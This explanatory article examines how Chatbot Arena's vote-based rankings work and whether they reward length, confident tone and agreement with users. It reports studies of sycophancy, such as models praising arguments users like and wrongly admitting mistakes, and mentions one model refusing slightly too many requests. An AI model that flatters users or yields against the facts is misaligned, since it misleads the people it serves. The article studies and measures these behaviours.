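# How crowdsourced preference leaderboards may push AI developers toward models that please voters

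## How anonymous votes become a ranking, 2023

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on people's choices between two answers. A visitor to a website types a question, reads replies from two unnamed language models (programs of the kind behind ChatGPT) and picks the reply they prefer. A statistical procedure turns many thousands of these choices into one score per model, which determines the model's rank.

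The largest preference leaderboard opened in late April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was made by members of LMSYS, a research group. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper critical of the ranking's later practices, says LMSYS grew out of a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the leaderboard's move to its own website in September 2024. The leaderboard became known as LMArena, and the company that now runs it shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its main text ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes.

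AI developers cite these ranks, but voters can prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. A model may win because its answers are correct, but also because they are long, sound confident or agree with the voter. If a high rank is valuable, developers have a motive to build models that do whatever wins votes. People disagree about how far this motive pushes developers toward answers that please voters more than they help them, and the dispute depends on details of how the votes and scores work.

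### Why fixed tests fell short

In early 2023 new chat models appeared almost weekly, and nobody had a good way to compare them. The standard tests were fixed, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that a program can grade by matching letters. Chat has no answer key, and in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched Arena on 3 May, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argued that it is very hard to write a program that judges the quality of replies to open-ended questions. They wrote that evaluators therefore typically have to rely on people comparing answers in pairs.

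A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, made the complaint more sharply: people strongly preferred models trained to chat over the base models they were built from, yet the two scored almost the same on MMLU and similar tests. The paper compares LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, with Vicuna-13B, the chat model LMSYS built from it. The researchers gave both models an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated the phrase about increasing the money supply three times, while Vicuna wrote three paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. Almost anyone would pick Vicuna's reply, but a multiple-choice test would not have shown the difference.

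Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates is also wrong. According to the paragraph, mortgage and car-loan rates may go up when the Fed buys bonds, but bond purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that judged the example, described the reply as relevant and accurate.

### One battle

A battle is a single comparison. The visitor types any prompt, since Arena supplies none, and the platform draws two models to answer it. The replies appear side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both until they have a preference, and then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), LMSYS added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, a few days after Arena opened.

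Voters see the models' names only after they vote, which keeps famous brands from winning votes on reputation. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the reveal do not count toward the ranking. LMSYS also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, because otherwise a voter could ask each model who made it.

No one checks whether the winning answer is true. There is no reference answer, and voters do not have to explain their choice. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's main academic paper, that they ask voters only to pick the better of two replies because a consistent grading rubric is difficult to impose on so many different people. Arena's *How It Works* currently asks voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs." Careful voters may look things up, but many people ask a question because they do not know the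 answer, and those who don't look it up have only the two replies to go on.

### From votes to scores

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength s and model B has strength t, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s))

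If the two strengths are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as s rises further above t. The strengths can't be observed directly, so statisticians estimate them by maximum likelihood, using a computer to search for the set of strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, the estimated odds of winning equal wins divided by losses. With hundreds, the strengths are estimated from all the pairs at once, so a new model can be ranked against all its rivals after battling only some of them. This matters because 427 models form more than 90,000 possible pairs.

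The strengths come out as small decimals, so Arena stretches them onto a scale that resembles chess ratings. In a copy of LMSYS's ranking code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software, the rule is

Arena score = 1000 + 400 × (strength ÷ ln 10)

followed by a shift that pins LLaMA-13B at 800. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the rescaling "purely cosmetic", and only gaps between scores carry any meaning. If a and b are the two Arena scores, the win probability becomes

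P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A 400-point lead therefore means ten-to-one odds of winning. For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and the expected win rate is 1/1.56, or about 64%.

| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The same formula run backwards gives the price of a habit. Suppose two models are equally good and win half their battles against each other. One developer then finds some trait, perhaps a warmer opening line, that lifts its model's share from 50% to 55%. The odds go from 1 to 55/45, or 1.22; the base-10 logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.087; multiplied by 400, that makes 35 points. Five more votes in every hundred may not sound like much, but on Arena's list of 22 November 2026 the first model stood 7 points above the second and only 26 above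 the tenth. A trait worth 35 points could carry a model from tenth place to first, provided that its rivals lacked the trait and the ranking made no allowance for it. (Since 2024 Arena has been able to estimate and remove the effect of length and formatting, a correction it calls style control.)

Models this close in score are also hard to rank reliably. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model's score is listed. By a standard sampling calculation, 1,000 votes against equal opponents leave a model's win rate uncertain by about three percentage points either way, or a little over 20 points of score. Because of this uncertainty, the site shows a range of plausible ranks next to each model's position.

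Arena first ranked models with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Its first table covered nine models and 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B led with 1169 and LLaMA-13B was eighth with 932, a gap that implies Vicuna would win about 80% of their battles. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they can improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the group switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 because released models mostly stay the same and the operator has the full record of battles. The switch produced steadier scores.

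The procedure simplifies the votes in two ways. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, and its code treated "both are bad" votes the same way, so two excellent replies and two useless ones could affect the scores identically. The procedure also gives each model a single strength, averaged over whatever people happen to ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts per topic, using another version of GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. If voters had asked more about films, the gap between the two models would have shrunk without any change in either one.

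### What a vote can express

A user might paste in an essay that relies on a false date and ask for an opinion. One reply corrects the date in two plain sentences, while the other misses the error and praises the argument under bold headings. The site records the same click whatever the reason for the vote. A vote for the first reply probably means that it was right, but a vote for the second may mean that it was well presented or pleasant to receive, and the voter may not know which.

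Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang draw part of this distinction in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They imagine one model that is accurate but terse and another that is less accurate but gives long, "flowery" answers, and they concede that there is no one-dimensional answer to which is better. Their example contrasts correctness with presentation. Pleasantness is a separate quality, since a reply can flatter the user in a single unformatted line.

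Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the user's own interests call for correction. If the essay's date had been correct, praise for it would have been warranted, and a voter who rewarded that praise would have made no mistake. Models differ widely in a closely related habit, challenging questions that rest on nonsensical premises. In test results Arena published in March 2026, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models.

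How a model behaves in such cases depends heavily on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which shapes how it answers people. Much of post-training uses preference data, which records which of two answers people chose. Developers often use these records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human choices. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes a reward model as scoring each answer separately, with the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one. The developer then has the language model write many answers and adjusts it toward those that score well. If people in the records tended to choose flattery, the reward model can learn to score flattery highly, and the language model can learn to flatter.

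Chen and colleagues point out that people's pairwise choices are used both to train models and to rank them. This makes it harder to blame leaderboards for sycophancy, since a developer that had never heard of Arena could still produce a sycophantic model by training on its own raters' choices. For the leaderboard itself to push developers toward pleasing voters, votes must reward pleasing answers over and above correct ones, a high rank must be worth competing for, and developers must be able to find out what wins votes and change their models accordingly. Even then, the change harms users only if they lose something by it, because a friendlier model that stays accurate is just nicer to use.

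### The case for counting votes

In slides for a machine-learning conference, Arena founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" for language models. Much of the point holds even if "ultimate" is too strong. People use chat models to get help, and a correct reply that they cannot follow does not help them. Multiple-choice tests don't measure clarity, sensible length or attention to what the person asked. Their fixed questions also leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memorization, whereas Arena's visitors write new prompts every day. In the first nine months, about 90,000 people cast some 240,000 votes on conversations in more than 100 languages. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the total.

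To test the voters, the Chatbot Arena researchers had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and a similar set against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students judged the answers blind and checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The crowd agreed with an individual expert between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5, so on the harder comparison the crowd came close to the level at which experts agree among themselves. The researchers took this as validation of the votes, and it is for separating a strong model from a weak one. They attributed most of the remaining shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against Llama, the voters undervalued the better model but still put it far ahead, giving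 GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the battles, while the experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%.

Comparative votes have also held up well as voters became harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. For the same pair, the share of voters who answered "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is an advantage over asking for marks out of ten, because voters' standards can change without affecting which answer they prefer. But comparison does not protect against a stable preference for the wrong thing, such as flattery.

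The voters are not a cross-section of users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and noted that their study measured helpfulness but not safety. In 2023 the founders advised using votes together with tests of knowledge and skill. In June of that year Arena published three figures for each model: its score from 42,000 votes, its MMLU result, and its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. In the accompanying post, Arena asked readers to treat all three as "guiding references."

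## First evidence of what raters reward, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Arena's ranking did not show how often people chose an answer because it was right and how often because it was long or agreeable. Several groups of researchers looked for evidence by studying paid raters. Researchers who hire raters can control what those raters see, for example by planting an error in an answer to see whether anyone marks it down.

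### Length and factual errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether raters mind errors more than brevity. They used 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out coding, mathematics and creative writing as too demanding or too subjective for ordinary raters. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others imitated a learner of English who makes spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. Wu and Aji reviewed the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the requested mistakes.

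The raters were 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a question and two unnamed answers side by side, much as in a battle, and chose the better one or a tie. Together they judged 5,280 pairs, which compared every version with every other in both orders. Wu and Aji also gave 200 of the pairs to 20 people they called experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which is a qualification in English more than in the subjects of the questions. They then used each group's choices to give every version an Elo score, on the same scale as Arena scores.

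| Version of the answer | Score from paid crowd | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

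The paid crowd rated a correct answer 121 Elo points lower when its length was halved, but rated a long answer only 66 points lower when it contained three major factual errors. By the Elo formula, the long answer with major errors would beat the short correct one about 58% of the time. The errors were obvious. One sample answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress, along with "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The experts disliked short answers about as much as the crowd did, taking off 133 points, but they noticed or minded major errors more and took off 270 points for them.

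Wu and Aji also concluded that raters forgive factual errors more readily than bad grammar, but their crowd scores give this little support. Answers with grammar mistakes scored only 10 points below answers with major factual errors, and answers with spelling mistakes scored higher than both. Each crowd score rests on about 880 comparisons, so a standard sampling calculation gives it a margin of error of a little over 20 points either way. The experts' scores are much less precise, because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but a 270-point gap is still hard to attribute to chance.

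In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped the experts little because they had already been weighing accuracy. The crowd workers still barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. On accuracy alone, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. Wu and Aji described the workers as indecisive and warned against relying too heavily on crowd judgments.

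These findings may apply only partly to Arena. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task and answered questions they had not asked, so they had reason to hurry and little reason to care about the answers. Arena visitors choose their own questions and may want the answers. Programmers can also run the code a model returns, whereas Wu and Aji left out coding questions. However, Arena visitors also overlook factual errors, and they can vote without the 20-second delay imposed on the workers. The instructions may also matter. Wu and Aji found the workers' preference for longer answers unsurprising because level of detail was among the requested criteria, whereas Arena asks only which answer is better.

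Other paid raters also preferred longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. It cautions that this does not show raters value length for its own sake, since longer answers often contain more detail. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, human raters slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then shrank. Results from comparing 50-word and 100-word answers are therefore a poor guide to how much a model would gain by lengthening a 400-word answer to 800 words.

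Training can magnify even a modest preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that training language models against reward models improved their scores largely by making their answers longer. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, they still got most of the improvement. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had picked up a length bias from the preference data.

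Evidence from a public voting site came later. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed more than 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors write their own prompts and choose between two unnamed models. With formatting, vocabulary and the identity of the models held constant, an answer longer than its rival by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) had 8.3% higher odds of winning. In an even match, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. The effect is in the same direction as Wu and Aji's, but small. The result is also only an association, and Zilinskas and colleagues note that a longer answer may win because it is more complete.

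### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked whether a confident tone makes raters miss errors. Blunsom and Bartolo worked at Cohere, which sells language models, and two of the models in the study were Cohere's. The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. All were native English speakers with perfect approval records, and they earned a median of more than £13 an hour.

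Hosking and colleagues first estimated how much various errors lower an answer's overall rating. One group of raters marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, going off topic or getting facts wrong. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information the user had supplied also lowered it, but by much less.

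In the main experiment, the researchers put different instructions in front of the prompt and had the same models answer under each one. One instruction called for a cautious and uncertain response, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one, as if from someone very knowledgeable. Two others varied how complex the language was. The raters, who did not see the instructions, marked errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rate.

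| Hidden instruction | Answers in which paid raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did when the answers sounded unsure, about a fifth as many when the models were given no instruction about tone, and under a tenth as many when the answers sounded authoritative. They missed these errors even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

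Two features of the design weaken the result somewhat. The researchers' 300 answers were spread over five conditions, so each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three answers, too few to conclude that the authoritative instruction made models less accurate. The cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers as well as their style. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from these figures, but the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment does support the finding that raters reported the fewest errors in the answers that sounded most certain, while the researchers did not find fewer errors in those answers.

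The evidence that raters prefer answers containing errors is weaker than the evidence that they miss the errors. Ratings of assertiveness and quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68 (where 1 would be a perfect match), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused which, because people may also perceive a good answer as a confident one. When they instructed models to sound authoritative, quality ratings rose only slightly, while instructing them to sound cautious produced the worst-rated answers. These figures suggest that sounding unsure lowers a model's ratings more than sounding extra confident raises them.

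The study collected no battle votes, so it can't show how many votes a confident tone gains. Its error-spotting result probably applies to public voters too, at least on questions where they don't know the answer, because the Prolific raters, unlike Arena's visitors, were told to check facts. The result should matter less when a visitor already knows the subject and is testing the models.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) studied phrases that signal how sure a speaker is, such as "I'm certain" or "I think". It found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether the confidence was stated or implied. It traced the models' overconfidence to training on the choices of human raters, who were biased against expressions of uncertainty. The participants all lived in the United States, but a follow-up with native speakers of several languages, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models,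 across languages* (2025), found the same overreliance elsewhere. It also found that the wording varies by language. In Japanese, 59% of such phrases from OpenAI's GPT-4o softened a claim, while in Mandarin 80% strengthened it.

### Agreement with the user

Unlike length and tone, agreement can't be judged from an answer alone, because it depends on what the user said first. A user who has stated a belief may like hearing it confirmed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in data that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had already used for training. Paid crowd-workers had produced the data by picking the more helpful of two replies. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

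Sharma and colleagues first tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The models praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Because all five models had been trained on human feedback, the researchers asked whether the feedback itself rewarded agreement.

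They drew 15,000 pairs of replies at random and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 traits. Which reply is more truthful, which is more authoritative, which is funnier, which agrees better with the beliefs the user stated? Each comparison became a number φ, which was +1 if reply A had more of the trait, −1 if reply B had more, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then estimated a weight α for each trait:

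P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with traits of answers in place of strengths of models. A weight of zero means the trait makes no difference. A weight of 0.24 means that if two replies are alike in every other listed trait, people choose the one with more of this trait about 56% of the time. That shift of about six percentage points from an even split is roughly the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single trait.

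Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive traits, and it remained so after removing parts of the data or dropping other traits from the regression. In some runs an authoritative tone predicted choices better, which fits what Hosking and colleagues saw on Prolific. Raters also favored truthful responses. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, so the listed traits account for much of what such a reward model learns.

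The analysis was observational, using choices that people had already made, and GPT-4 labelled the replies. The agreement trait is also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which reply "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user, so a reply that respects a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe would score well, as would one that endorses a correct belief. Holding truthfulness constant deals with part of the problem, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell what was true.

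In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested sycophancy more directly. They collected 266 common misconceptions, from climate change being a hoax to the sun looking yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one correcting the user with an explanation and the other agreeing persuasively. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

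The agreeable reply to each misconception was the one a reward model rated best out of 4,096 written by a model instructed to agree. The experiment therefore shows more about how well very persuasive flattery can work than about how often people fall for ordinary flattery.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

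When Sharma and colleagues sampled 32 replies and kept the one this reward model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often and were less swayed by users' guesses. Some kinds of sycophancy did rise during the actual training of Claude 2, but sycophancy was already present before that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three open models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as after it.

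The crowd-workers in the misconception experiment were judging replies to somebody else, and Sharma and colleagues expected this distance to make them more reliable. An Arena voter who types a false claim is the person the reply flatters or corrects, and may resent the correction. But the voter can also look the claim up, which the crowd-workers could not do, and may have typed it as a test, knowing it was false.

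Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, who work at Meta, reanalyzed the same Anthropic data in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), judging the user's claim as well as the reply. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases, the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and neither in the rest. This gap was 14.5 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim, where agreement is warranted, and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts. Much of what Sharma and colleagues measured in the paid raters' choices may therefore have been a preference for replies that rightly agreed, although a reward model trained on those choices could still learn to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a modest overall lean toward agreement in Arena votes.

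### What nobody had measured by mid-2024

By mid-2024 there was fairly strong evidence that paid raters reward length, and more qualified evidence that they reward confidence and agreement. This evidence did not show how those preferences affect a public ranking, which depends on how much each trait influences public voters and how much the ranked models differ in it. If every model wrote answers of the same length, even a strong preference for long answers would not change the ranking.

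If Arena's voters rewarded agreement as strongly as the largest effect in the regression on Anthropic's data, an agreeable reply would win 56% of otherwise even battles. A model with this advantage in every battle would gain about 42 points of Arena score. But agreement can only help when the user has stated something to agree with. If that happened in one battle in ten, the gain would be about 4 points, and less if rival models were agreeable too. Every answer has a length and a tone, so these could affect the score more than agreement does, even if their effect per battle were smaller.

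Nobody knew how much of voters' preference for longer answers was a mistake, either. The longer of two correct answers may be more helpful, so a ranking that removed the whole effect of length could take away credit the longer answer had earned. Arena had both the answers and the votes, so it was well placed to estimate at least the size of the effect, and its researchers published their own figures for length later in 2024.

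## Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting, 2024

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that Arena's voters ranked near the top. According to EEWorld, a Chinese electronics news site, it tied for first place at one point with the much larger GPT-4o. Many people who used both small and large models found this hard to believe. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that people would expect the model to be nowhere near the top three in a ranking by peak ability. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, recalled that many people considered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models the best available for most of 2024, yet the models struggled on Arena. By late August GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3 Opus was sixteenth.

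LMSYS released 1,000 of GPT-4o-mini's battles so that people could look for the reason. Lambert read through them, concentrating on those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and noticed that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Goedecke argued that voters can no longer judge the content of answers once models pass a certain level. He asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he could not say which was better. A voter who cannot judge the content can still choose by length and layout.

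Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, in the LMSYS post *Does style matter?* on 28 August 2024. The post gives the example of a terse, accurate model and a flowery one.

### A method first used on an automated judge

Statisticians routinely add variables to a regression to separate one influence from another. A few months before LMSYS did this with votes, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did it with a ranking that uses no voters. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same fixed set of 805 instructions. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

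The judge favored long answers so strongly that developers could raise a model's score just by asking it to write more. Dubois and colleagues showed this with the baseline model. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible.

They then estimated what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression that predicted the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length, and how difficult each instruction was for the baseline. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before.

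The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (the p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Arena's ranking did not yet have style control, so the corrected scores agreed better with human votes that still reflected people's own preference for length. The most likely reason is that the GPT-4 judge overvalued length even more than people did. That is a good reason to correct the judge, but it is only weak evidence on whether Arena's votes needed correcting.

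Proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, gained most from the adjustment. Claude 3 Opus's win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, moving it up five places. Open models trained on human feedback fell most. Dubois and colleagues took this as consistent with the idea that developers of open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. But Singhal and colleagues had found that training on preference data lengthens answers anyway, so these developers may not have been aiming at the ranking.

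### Adding style to the regression

Arena's Bradley–Terry model is already a logistic regression. Its data form a table with a row for each battle and a column for each model. In each row, the model on the left gets 1, the model on the right gets −1, and all the others get 0. A last column records 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The fitted coefficients are the models' strengths.

Style control adds four columns to the spreadsheet, one each for the answer's length, its headers, its bold text and its lists. LMSYS measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text. For each feature, it compared the amount in answer A with the amount in answer B:

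(A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. For a 20-token difference, the formula gives 0.02 if the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled each feature by its standard deviation across battles, so that differences in length and headers are in comparable units.

Call the four rescaled differences z₁ to z₄. If s and t are again the strengths of the two models, then

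P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Sharma and colleagues had used the same curve to find which traits of an answer predicted paid raters' choices. Here the regression estimates the effects of the traits and the strengths of the models together. Each γ, a style coefficient, measures how strongly a feature predicts votes once the regression accounts for which models are competing. The strengths s and t become the models' expected performance when their answers do not differ in length or formatting. Sorting the models by these strengths gives the adjusted ranking.

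The method can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length only because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. Suppose GPT-4o-mini meets Claude 3.5 Sonnet a thousand times, and its answer is three times as long as Claude's in some battles and about the same length in others. If it wins more often when its answer is much longer, the length coefficient rises, and whatever lead it keeps at equal lengths counts as strength. In an interview for Latent Space's *In the Arena*, Angelopoulos said the extra coefficient would "kind of suck out the predictive power of length." The method estimates a single length coefficient from all the models' battles and applies it to every model and question.

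The formula is cruder for formatting than for length. If one answer has a single bold phrase and the other has none, the result is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0), or 1. If the first answer has forty bold phrases, the result is still 1, so the adjustment treats light and heavy formatting the same when the other answer has none.

### What length was worth

LMSYS estimated the coefficients with all four features in the regression, and again with formatting alone and length alone.

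| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient with formatting only | Gain in Arena score per standard deviation, all four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 43 points |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 5 points |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 4 points |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 3 points |

The last column follows from the formula. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, but one answer is longer by one standard deviation of the rescaled measure, the odds that the longer answer wins are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. That is a 56% chance. Dividing 0.249 by ln 10 (about 2.303) and multiplying by 400 converts this advantage to 43 points of Arena score.

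Without the division by ln 10, the answer would be 100 points. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *RSI Arena* that the division is needed. They built a small preference leaderboard for models trained by AI agents and fitted the votes by Arena's method. In their version of the equation, ln 10 multiplies the models' ratings but not the style terms, so the style coefficients are on the natural logarithmic scale.

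The adjustment subtracts the effect of length and formatting from a model's raw lead. If a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than a rival's, with the same formatting, and the model wins 60% of their battles, its raw lead is 70 points. Length accounts for 43 of those points, leaving an adjusted lead of 27, or an expected win rate of 54% at equal length.

How many extra words this takes depends on the standard deviation, which LMSYS did not give in its post. If it were 0.3, an answer of 130 tokens would be one standard deviation longer than an answer of 70, and doubling an answer's length would be worth about 48 points. If it were 0.2, doubling would be worth about 72 points. Both are well below the 121 points that a correct answer lost with Wu and Aji's paid raters when it was shortened from 100 words to 50. Length seems to have swayed Arena's visitors less than it swayed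 the paid raters, although the comparison is loose because many of Arena's answers are much longer than 100 words.

LMSYS described formatting as a second-order effect. The estimate for one feature also depends on which others are in the regression. In the table, lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when the regression included formatting but not length. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the earlier estimate had included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length barely changed, from 0.267 without formatting to 0.249 with it.

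In July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that Arena's style coefficients had been fairly stable over time, but they may differ for other voters and models. When Huang and colleagues estimated coefficients from their own vote data, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17) in the first round. In the second round, length rose to 0.39 and bold text fell to about zero. These figures are rough because the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, and the models also changed between rounds. Still, a leaderboard that copied Arena's published coefficients instead of estimating its own could adjust its scores by the wrong amount.

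### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS published ranks before and after the adjustment, for all prompts and for a category of hard prompts that a classifier picks out. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

| Model (developer) | All prompts, raw rank | All prompts, adjusted rank | Hard prompts, raw rank | Hard prompts, adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
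| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (Meta) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

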